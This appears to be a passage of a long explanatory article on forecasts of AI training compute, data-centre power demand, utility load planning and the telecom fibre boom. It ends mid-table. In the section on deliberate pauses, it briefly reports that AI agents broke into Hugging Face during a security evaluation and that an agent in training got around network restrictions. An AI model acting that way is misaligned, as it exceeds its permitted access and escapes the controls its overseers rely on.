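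Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were a bigger problem than making the silicon. Two million H100s would use only about 5% of the capacity that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had for that generation of silicon. Manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory had nearly sold out until 2026.

Production capacity for chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory was expanding quickly. TSMC planned to raise its packaging output from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 35,000 a month at the end of 2024, and then by 60% annually through 2026. Memory makers were converting ordinary memory production lines to make high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI therefore assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30–100% a year. Its central estimate was that one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a training run in 2030, five times as many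 as the trend required.

### Data and latency

To convert a quantity of data into a training run, Epoch AI used the standard approximation

C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. It also used the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, which calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D/20 for N gives C = 0.3 × D², so ten times as much data supports a run 100 times larger. The same square turns a fiftyfold uncertainty about data into one of more than 2,000-fold about compute. Much of that uncertainty concerns images and video, since an image might be worth anything from 2 to 290 tokens of text.

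Latency limits training in a different way, because adding chips doesn't remove it. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, compares its predictions with the actual words and adjusts its parameters. The next step needs the adjusted parameters, so the steps must happen one after another. Within a step, the data passes through the model's layers in order, first forward to make the predictions and then backward to calculate the adjustments. Many chips can share the work of a layer, but they can't start on it before the previous layer has finished.

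Each layer needs four matrix multiplications in sequence, and the data passes through it twice, which makes eight. A multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100 chip, however small it is, and chips in the same server need another 9.2 microseconds to exchange results. Eight multiplications at 13.7 microseconds each come to about 110 microseconds per layer. The shortest possible training time is

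T = (D / B) × L × t

where B is the number of tokens in a batch, L the number of layers and t the minimum time per layer.

Epoch AI first applied this to a nine-month run with t at 120 microseconds and batches of 60 million tokens, the size people speculated OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The largest model that fits these limits has 700 trillion parameters. It would train on 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 233 million batches. Nine months is about 24 million seconds, so each batch can take a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers. The formula for C gives a total of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP for the run.

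A real cluster of that size would be slower, because chips in different servers take longer to communicate. At about 400 microseconds per layer, the limit falls to 7 × 10³⁰. Larger batches would raise the limit by reducing the number of steps, but beyond a certain batch size, the model learns little more from each step. If that threshold grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, as some researchers conjecture, the limit rises about tenfold.

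Developers could also reduce the delays. If the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, halving t allows a training run 2.8 times as large. But Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cautions that spending more on chips would not overcome the limit without better connections between them or more efficient training algorithms. Even the low estimate of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would allow about two more years of 4× annual growth after the trend reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

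### Estimates from 2025

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, took a simpler approach and extended the growth of the largest clusters. In their data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, the number of chips in leading clusters and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year, while hardware cost grew 1.9× and power demand 2.0×. They started from xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew 300 MW. Extending the trends to June 2030 gives a cluster with two million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion and a power demand of 9 GW.

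Pilz and colleagues thought developers could obtain the chips and the money. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of the annual production they projected. They expected power to be the main constraint, because no existing industrial site used close to the 9 GW needed. They suggested that developers would divide training among several sites.

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, again found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the largest in 2025.

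Training compute cannot outgrow the world's chip supply indefinitely. According to the report, the largest training runs used about 2.5% of installed AI computing power while they lasted. The installed total was growing 2.3× a year, while training compute was growing 4–5×. If runs did not get longer, their share would reach 100% after roughly five to seven years. A single developer would run short well before that, since it has only part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power for all purposes at the end of 2025, near the bottom of the 10–40% range in the 2024 study.

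Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation of the American electricity industry, forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4–16 GW. They expected training compute to keep growing 4–5× a year but run length only 10–20%, so power demand would rise 2.2–2.9× a year. Unlike the 2024 study, this forecast covers only demand. Epoch AI says it is not certain that suppliers could provide that much power by 2030, especially 16 GW.

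The earlier forecast of 6 GW and the 9 GW forecast by Pilz and colleagues both fall within this range. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these forecasts rely heavily on Epoch AI's data and assume recent growth continues.

### The argument from lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, both of Epoch AI, expect a slowdown even if no supply runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which they wrote in 2025, starts from the uncertainty about what larger models will earn. Few investors would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion, see how the resulting products sell and then decide about the next. Each round takes longer than the last, because larger clusters require slower kinds of construction:

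| What a developer has to do | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

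On average, each tenfold increase in the scale of computing power adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of computing equipment in 2025 and was expanding it 2.2× a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Edelman and Ho think lead times would delay it until about 2035. The largest training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two, because a developer can shift computing power from other work to training.

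Edelman and Ho consider several reasons why longer lead times might not slow growth. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's economic value before its release, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although such projects normally take one to two years. Edelman and Ho allow that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months of lead time, but they still expect growth to slow.

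So far, developers have started each new generation of clusters before seeing the results of the last one. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects five sites of more than 1.5 GW for 2027 and 2028, all of them already under construction. One is Meta's Hyperion, which Edelman and Ho had expected in late 2029 or 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, spending on computing power was growing about 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic in late 2026.

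These facts count against a slowdown by 2026, but they don't test the longest lead times in the table. If the clusters of 2030 need new chip factories, companies had to commit to those factories by about 2026. Edelman and Ho also seem to have been right about construction times, since a gigawatt-scale data centre still takes about two years to build.

### Forecast and fact at the end of 2026

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends year by year, so readers can check the first forecast. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives estimates for a Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

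| | Extrapolation for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 600 MW | 946 MW |
| Computing power, H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| Cost | $14 billion | $35.8 billion |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Pilz and colleagues counted only hardware, whereas Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the site. Subtracting construction at their rule of thumb of $10 billion per gigawatt leaves about $26 billion for hardware, still nearly double the forecast. The two sources may also define an H100-equivalent differently. But the power figure for Colossus 2 excludes cooling, so the gap in power is larger than the table shows.

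By November 2026 the largest site by power was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW. Pilz and colleagues had not expected any site to reach a gigawatt until June 2027. New Carlisle is also at the low end of the 1–5 GW range that Epoch AI's 2024 study gave for a single site in 2030. Colossus 2 still had the most computing power, an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected 1.4 million for 2026.

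Construction plans suggest that the electrical power of the largest data centers will grow more slowly from now on. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued from New Carlisle's current size, the record would be about 3.6 GW in the second quarter of 2028. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 GW by then. Pilz and colleagues forecast a similar 2 GW for June 2028, but 5 GW only a year later. Developers could still expand existing projects or spread training across several sites.

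Chip supply has grown much as the 2024 study expected. The study assumed that the number of chips made would rise 30–100% a year and the performance of each chip 44% a year, so the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.9–2.9× a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of 2.5× a year since 2024. Memory and packaging were still the bottleneck in 2025, so a supply can stay short for years and still grow fast enough to sustain the trend. In the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google AI chips equivalent to about two million H100s, roughly the number of H100s that analysts had expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024.

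The size of the training runs is harder to check. The 2024 study started from runs of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 4× a year would have doubled that to 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025. That month xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI lists as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same growth rate, training runs would reach about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by August 2026, but the developers of the leading closed models have not published how much compute they used.

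Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of whole companies, which combines research, training and running existing models, so it doesn't show how much went into a company's largest training run. The forecasts of power and chips have held up well so far, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the largest training runs are still on trend.

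### Willingness to invest and deliberate pauses

The 2024 study assessed what was technically feasible and left open whether companies would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. It suggested that investors might be persuaded to fund the growth if a model such as GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. OpenAI does not report revenue by model, but You and Bye put its total revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August 2026, a year after GPT-5 appeared. *AI in 2030* also treats investment as the largest uncertainty, although it considers the clusters planned up to 2028 already covered by companies' spending plans.

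A developer may decide against a larger training run even when it has the money for one. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue that pattern, but OpenAI chose a smaller run. Its large GPT-4.5 model had disappointed, and a data analyst at Epoch AI thinks OpenAI found it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI then gained more from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training also uses compute, so the shift doesn't have to end the growth in training compute.

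Political events can also slow the growth of computing power. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged in *Our latest work* that a prolonged closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the war in Iran could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't stop the expansion.

In the summer of 2026, developers also deliberately paused some training. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, the company suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around network restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident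 in additional safeguards.

The 2024 study did not model such decisions. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation among the most likely reasons for a break in the trend, but the companies chose these pauses themselves. The effect of a pause depends mostly on its length. If computing power for training grows 4× a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 5% below the trend at any later date. A pause of a full year would reduce the 2030 figure from 2 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, unless developers caught up by using the chips and power stations completed in the meantime for a larger run.

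## Electricity planning for nuclear plants, computers and data centres

A company can build a large data centre in about two years, but the power stations and transmission lines to serve it often take much longer. Utilities therefore rely on a load forecast, an estimate of how much electricity customers will need five, ten or even 40 years ahead. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, a large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build. An average overhead transmission line takes more than ten years, and the most recent US nuclear expansion took nearly two decades. To avoid supplying power years late, a utility has to start building before demand is certain, at the risk that the expected customers never come.

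### Washington State's nuclear plants

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters in the Pacific Northwest predicted serious electricity shortages by the 1980s. Demand had grown 7% a year for 20 years, and they assumed it would keep growing at that rate, doubling about every ten years. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities, began building five nuclear plants and sold municipal bonds to help pay for them.

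Electricity sales in the United States grew about 7% a year before 1973. The energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke that trend, and sales grew only about 2.3% a year over the ten years after 1973. Demand nearly doubles in ten years at 7% but rises only about 26% at 2.3%, so a utility that built for the higher rate would have had over 50% more capacity than its customers needed.

In July 1983 the supply system announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion of bonds it had sold to finance two of the five plants. The default was the largest by a US municipal borrower up to then. The bonds immediately lost nearly 90% of their value, and the final settlements took a decade. Only one of the five plants opened, and some customers in the region still pay for the others through their monthly bills.

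Construction costs had also risen several times over, so the load forecast was not the only cause. The two problems were connected, because demand had grown while customers were buying cheap hydropower, and electricity from the new plants was going to be far more expensive. Customers use less electricity when prices rise, so building the plants to meet the forecast demand would have reduced that demand.

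### Half of US electricity for computers

In 1999 Mark Mills and Peter Huber made a much bolder forecast in the *Forbes* article *Dig more coal – the PCs are coming*. They claimed that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and computing as a whole about 13%. They thought half of the grid's output could go to the digital economy within a decade.

To reach his estimate, Mills assumed that a typical personal computer and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts. He multiplied this by the number of machines and their hours of use, then added the energy used by servers and network equipment and the energy needed to manufacture all the hardware. At 1,000 watts each, a billion computers running at once would draw 1,000 gigawatts (GW), more than all the power stations in the United States combined could then supply.

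Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation item by item and replaced the assumptions with measurements. A typical desktop computer and monitor drew well under 200 watts. This and similar corrections to the other items reduced the internet's estimated share of US electricity use by a factor of about eight, to 1%. The laboratory later estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3% of US electricity.

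The error in the starting figure carried through to the forecast. For the share to rise from 13% to 50% in a decade, it would have to almost quadruple, and the same growth from 3% would have ended below 12%.

Even that would have been too high, because computers were becoming more efficient. Computing's electricity use equals the amount of computing divided by the computing done per unit of energy. Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, report that this efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years afterwards. At the later rate, efficiency grows about 31% a year, so electricity use rises only if computing grows faster.

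Data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, both in the United States and worldwide, and the industry responded by working on efficiency. Growth then slowed, and electricity use rose little from 2010 to 2018. Koomey estimated that data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026) reports that even in 2024, all computing, including in homes and offices, used about 6% of the world's electricity.

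But the flat years did not last either. Koomey puts data centres' share of US electricity at about 2% in 2020 and 4.4% in 2023. The installed computing power of AI chips has lately grown about 2.3× a year, much faster than efficiency improved in the years after 2000. According to Arshad's *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (2026), the Berkeley laboratory now projects that data centres could use up to 12% of US electricity by 2028. In Virginia, modelling by the Electric Power Research Institute suggests a share of nearly 60% by 2030. That state could therefore reach roughly the level forecast in 1999, two decades later than predicted.

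### What connection queues measure

After almost two decades of nearly flat demand, American utilities have raised their forecasts sharply. Koomey and colleagues, whose report Nvidia funded, compared forecasts with results for 14 utilities and grid operators that account for about three-quarters of US generation. Between 2009 and 2023 the forecasts were usually too high. The 2023 forecasts predicted growth of 26% by 2033, or about 2.4% a year, and Georgia Power expected 75%. In Texas, forecasters now expect demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, which requires growth of at least 7.2% a year, slightly more than the rate that misled planners in the Pacific Northwest.

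Since the 1970s, utilities have begun to base part of their forecasts on connection queues, the lists of customers who have applied to join the grid. When a data centre applies, the utility studies how it would affect the network. If the developer asks for 100 megawatts (MW) in 2030, the utility can add 100 MW to its forecast for that year. A queue can therefore show a change in demand that past trends would not.

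Utilities' queues also include many data centres that nobody will build. Developers often approach several utilities about the same project to compare prices, incentives and waiting times. If a company wants one 500 MW data centre and applies to four utilities, their queues together contain 2,000 MW of requests for a project that will use 500 MW. Koomey and colleagues point out that there is no public national register that would expose such duplicates.

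Other applicants withdraw because the connection costs too much or their financing fails. Even a data centre that opens may draw less power than the developer requested. Developers often ask for an oversized connection at first and then install servers gradually, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

AEP Ohio, a utility, introduced stricter requirements for data centres in 2025, and its data-centre queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. The 17 GW drop is about equal to the capacity of all the power stations in Oregon. Some of the projects that left the queue may have moved to another state rather than being speculative, but a planner in Ohio who had built for 30 GW would have built far too much.

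Some utilities now give each project a probability according to its stage of development. For example, a queue might contain 2 GW of projects under construction, 5 GW with land and permits, and 20 GW with only an application. If the utility expects 90%, 50% and 10% of these groups to materialise, its forecast is 1.8 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.3 GW, compared with 27 GW for a simple count. The result depends heavily on the last probability, which the utility has the least experience estimating. If it were 30%, the forecast would rise to 10.3 GW.

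Growth in US electricity use has picked up, though it is still modest for the country as a whole. Use has risen by more than 4% since late 2022, more than in the previous 15 years combined, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* dates the turn to 2024, by which time data centres had reversed a six-decade decline in the growth rate. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts an increase of close to 2% for 2026, a little below the 2.4% a year that utilities predicted in 2023.

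### The IEA's forecast for 2030

The IEA starts from manufacturers' annual server sales rather than from the queues. It also uses satellite images to track construction of 93 large AI data centres. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, it estimates that the capacity of these sites rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and will reach about 50 GW when they are complete. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that data centres of all kinds have 120 GW of capacity worldwide today, and that the IEA expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade.

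Counting servers avoids the need to estimate how much electricity each use of AI will take, which changes quickly. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A forecast that applied today's average energy per query to future users could therefore be much too high or much too low.

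Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. In a special report earlier in 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) predicted that they would use 950 TWh in 2030, and its *World Energy Outlook* now predicts about 1,000. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the agency expects shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory and power equipment to persist, and says "they moderate our outlook". These shortages explain why the IEA raised its forecast only slightly.

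The effect is easiest to see by extending the growth of 2025 for five more years:

| | Growth in 2025 | Increase by 2030 at that rate | Increase the IEA forecast in its special report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 17% | 2.2× | About 2× |
| AI-focused data centres | 50% | 7.6× | 3× |

The IEA's forecast for data centres as a whole is close to a simple extrapolation, but it assumes that growth in those that specialise in AI will fall from 50% a year to an average of about 25%. Some slowdown is likely as the base grows, but this assumption makes a great difference. AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Epoch AI finds that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled each year. If AI capacity kept doubling each year, it would reach 240 GW at the end of 2028, which is about as much as the IEA expects for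 all of the world's data centres in 2030.

The agency is known for underestimating the growth of solar power for years, but its projection for data centres in 2025 was accurate. In its special report, it said that investment could relieve the shortages and, together with more energy-intensive uses of AI, raise demand above its central forecast after 2030.

### Whether power will hold AI back

Others expect the shortage of power to last. The investment bank Goldman Sachs warned in October 2026 that energy bottlenecks would stall the AI race. *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Madison Mills, 2026) quotes Jason Tofsky, the bank's head of investment banking for digital infrastructure, as saying that power is "probably the forever bottleneck." The bank points out that new US power plants and storage projects typically take about five years from applying for a grid connection to starting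 operation. Projects totalling 2,600 GW are waiting, more than twice the grid's existing capacity, although many will never be built.

Goldman Sachs expects data centres' power demand in 2030 to be 2.7 times its 2025 level, while the IEA expects it only to double. Some of the demand Goldman Sachs forecasts might go unmet, but a bottleneck that still allowed growth of around 20% a year would delay projects without stopping the expansion.

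In support of the pessimistic view, the insurance broker Howden says that since 2000 the power going to data centres has risen 19% a year and US grid capacity only 2%. The 19% figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence. At that rate, data centres' power would grow about 77-fold in 25 years, whereas Koomey and colleagues report that it doubled from 2000 to 2005 and grew little for most of the 2010s.

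Comparing the 19% growth of data centres with the 2% growth of the grid is also misleading, because the grid is so much larger. Howden estimates that data centres took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. Growth of 19% would therefore add 0.95% of grid capacity in a year, less than half of what the grid adds. If both rates continued, data centres would need more than the grid's entire annual addition from about 2030. They would run short earlier than that, because factories and households also need new capacity and much of it is in the wrong place for data centres.

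In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, developers have already planned data centres whose combined capacity far exceeds the local grid's present peak load. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, might eventually have 20 buildings. The Information reported that the grid operator could supply only eight of them until new transmission lines were ready. Transformers were so scarce that, according to an OpenAI manager, the company had almost considered assembling its own.

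The essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Anson Ho and three colleagues, Epoch AI, December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. A developer might pay to get around a slow grid because, by a rough calculation, electricity costs much less than the data centre itself. Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre, cost an estimated $38 billion per gigawatt, or $7.6 billion a year if written off over five years. Running each gigawatt all year costs another $0.7 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays for electricity.

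Electricity is therefore less than a tenth of the total. Doubling its price would add $0.7 billion a year, about as much as leaving the equipment idle for five weeks would cost. A developer facing a wait of several years for a grid connection could pay far more for electricity and still be better off, as long as someone had power to sell.

Many data centre developers are trying to supply their own electricity. The think tank IFP recommends on-site plants because permits for transmission lines and grid connections for new power stations can take ten years in the United States. By August 2026, companies had planned about 180 GW of gas plants for American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas-fired capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*.

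But gas turbines are scarce too. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) reports that late deliveries will probably delay most of the planned capacity until the 2030s. The IEA estimates that on-site gas will power 15–27 GW of data centres worldwide by 2030, about 13–23% of the 120 GW it expects the world to add. Satellite images showed that only about one in five of the US projects had begun clearing land or building.

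An on-site plant also needs more capacity than the data centre's demand because an isolated site, unlike the grid, cannot draw on other power stations when a generator fails or demand jumps. The IEA calculates that reliable supply requires 30–70% more, so a 1 GW data centre would need 1.3–1.7 GW of generators. The extra capacity is affordable on the figures above, but it uses up scarce turbines faster.

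The argument from cost shows that AI companies can outbid other buyers, but higher bids won't increase the supply of turbines in 2027. High prices give manufacturers a reason to expand, but until they do, one company's purchase may leave another customer waiting. Goldman Sachs's "forever" has less support, because the capacity of the AI data centres that the IEA tracks grew nearly tenfold in two years, even though difficulty getting power delayed individual sites.

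### Local opposition

Money is less effective at overcoming local opposition to data centres. Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that developers had cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition. On 3 November, American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A survey the previous summer found that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area, including 70% of those under 30. New York State has considered halting construction of large data centres for a year.

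Much of the anger about data centres concerns electricity bills. The *World Energy Outlook* finds no clear relationship yet between the growth of data centres and electricity prices. Where the grid has spare capacity, a new customer can even lower other customers' bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. But averages can hide local increases. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University, whose study Arshad describes, estimate that data centres raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Since wholesale costs make up 30–50% of a household bill, a 20% rise in wholesale prices would add about 6–10% to the bill if suppliers passed all of it on.

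Feng and You also estimate that in the four grids they studied, data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused, and other customers paid the rest. Charging data centres for more of these costs might soften the opposition, and would cost developers little compared with what they spend on chips. Residents would still have reasons to object, such as noise, water use and the loss of land, and an on-site gas plant could give them more.

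Local bans on data centres can make load forecasts too high in one region and too low in another. A developer who loses a vote may cancel the project or move it to a region where forecasters had not expected it. Tax policy can have the same effect. Georgia exempts qualifying data centre equipment from all sales tax, and at least nine states have considered repealing such incentives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that one such decision can make years of forecasting obsolete.

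### Planning without a single forecast

A planner who can't tell which forecast is right can still compare the harm from building too little capacity with the harm from building too much. Too little can cause blackouts. During a heatwave in August 2020, demand in California exceeded the level that officials had planned for, and grid operators ordered utilities to cut off customers. Nearly half a million people lost power over two days. Building too much leaves customers or investors paying for plants they don't need, as happened in Washington.

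A standard rule from inventory planning shows how the two costs affect the decision. Let each gigawatt of unused capacity cost O and each missing gigawatt cost U. The expected cost is lowest when the planner builds up to the point where the probability that demand will exceed capacity is

O / (O + U)

If a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, the planner should accept a 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, chance of a shortage. That means building enough capacity to meet demand in four out of five possible outcomes, which will usually be more than customers need. Utilities' long record of high forecasts may partly reflect this caution. But a utility that inflates its forecast and then adds a safety margin counts the same risk twice.

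The rule requires a probability for each level of demand, and nobody has reliable probabilities for demand from AI. The Electric Power Research Institute's highest projection for US data centres is more than twice its lowest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists therefore recommends that planners consider a wide range of scenarios and look for investments that make sense in most of them. If seven of nine scenarios require a certain power plant, building it may be a safe choice. The utility can then prepare for the other two, for example by building in stages or by making the data centres share the loss.

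Deposits are one way to share the cost of unused capacity with developers. They also improve the forecast, because a developer who has to pay for a place in the queue has less reason to apply in four regions at once. Under a take-or-pay contract, a data centre's owner compensates the utility for power the owner promised to buy but did not use. An owner who reserves 500 MW and uses 300 still pays something for the other 200. Such payments reduce O for the utility's other customers in the formula above. Halving O lowers the acceptable risk of a shortage from 20% to about 11%, which justifies building more.

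Flexible connections can reduce the amount of new capacity a utility needs. The IEA suggests offering data centres earlier access to the grid if they agree to use less power when supply is tight. Most grids have spare capacity outside a limited number of peak hours, and a data centre with batteries or its own generators can keep running during those hours. The utility can then postpone some construction until it knows more about demand.

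Contracts carry their own risk. Eighty-eight utilities signed take-or-pay agreements for two nuclear plants in Washington State, promising to pay whether or not the plants ever produced electricity. In June 1983, the state's Supreme Court ruled that Washington's public utilities had lacked the authority to make that promise, and the bonds for the plants went into default within weeks. A private data centre company can legally sign such an agreement, but the utility still depends on the company's ability to pay. If demand for AI fell sharply, many of these companies could fail at the same time, just when the utility had the most unused capacity.

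## Demand forecasts in the optical fibre boom and in AI

American telecommunications companies spent over $100 billion on optical fibre between 1998 and 2000, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), but customers came much too slowly. Many of the companies went bankrupt soon afterwards, although internet traffic kept growing. The four largest investors in AI data centres now spend $100 billion about every six weeks, and some critics expect them to build too far ahead of demand as well.

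### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

The claim that network traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. UUNet ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that join smaller networks. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 *Wall Street Journal* article by Dreazen, traces the first formal mention to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted the estimate from UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell.

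In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce stated in the introduction to *The Emerging Digital Economy* that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". Six pages later it named UUNet as the source. The AP news agency opened its story with the figure and attributed it to the government, which made one company's estimate look like an official statistic. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up.

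Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, compared the claim with the last reliable measurements. Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation funded the US backbone, which carried about 15 terabytes a month. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that doubling every three months would have multiplied this traffic by almost 17 million in six years. Each of the world's 500 million internet users would then have accounted for about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them were online for less than an hour a day, using modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second.

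The table compares Odlyzko's estimates of US backbone traffic, from *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*, with what the traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Doubling every 100 days from 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
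| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim had once been nearly true. Traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, or tenfold a year, doubling about every 110 days. Web browsers and flat-rate access had opened the internet to the general public. But growth fell back to about 100% a year in 1997, as Coffman and Odlyzko reported in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998).

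Few companies published their traffic after 1994, so the later figures are rough. Odlyzko counts any growth between 70% and 150% a year as doubling, and the consulting firm RHK estimated 200%. Even RHK's figure is far below the claim. Doubling every 100 days means that traffic grows each year by a factor of

2^(365/100) ≈ 12.6

If traffic doubles each year, the forecast is 12.6 / 2 = 6.3 times too high after one year. After three years, it is 6.3³ ≈ 250 times too high.

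Odlyzko later went back to the original statements, and in 2010 he explained on a mailing list for network operators that O'Dell and the WorldCom executive John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about capacity, and only about UUNet's own network. At a 1998 conference, an engineer asked Sidgmore about traffic growth and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either of them noticing. UUNet was winning customers from its rivals, so its network could grow faster than the internet as a whole. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked at WorldCom, defended the figure as an honest description of orders from internet providers.

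The figure is doubtful even as a statement about capacity. By 2000 O'Dell was saying that each year traffic doubled and capacity had to grow eightfold. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, tested this against UUNet's claim to have about 250,000 miles of high-speed line, enough to circle the earth ten times. Dividing that by eight for each of the previous six years implies that UUNet had less than one mile at the end of 1994.

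Engineers at the large networks could see that the claim was wrong, but few said so in public. In late 2000, managers at AT&T's internet service were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Odlyzko recalls that many of the managers seemed disappointed when he persuaded them that it only doubled. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the company was gaining market share, but the belief that it was falling behind had helped the managers get money for expansion.

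### The error about supply

The miscalculation involved supply as well as demand. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* compares the long-distance network at the end of 1997 with the network at the end of 2001. Companies had laid enough cable to increase the miles of fibre fivefold. Engineers had also developed wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colours of light through one fibre at once, each carrying separate data. This multiplied what a fibre could carry by about 100, and cable owners only had to change the equipment at the ends of the cable. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

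Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of the network. Odlyzko's shares and growth rates for 1997 reproduce the result:

| Use | Bandwidth at the end of 1997 | Growth per year | Bandwidth after four years |
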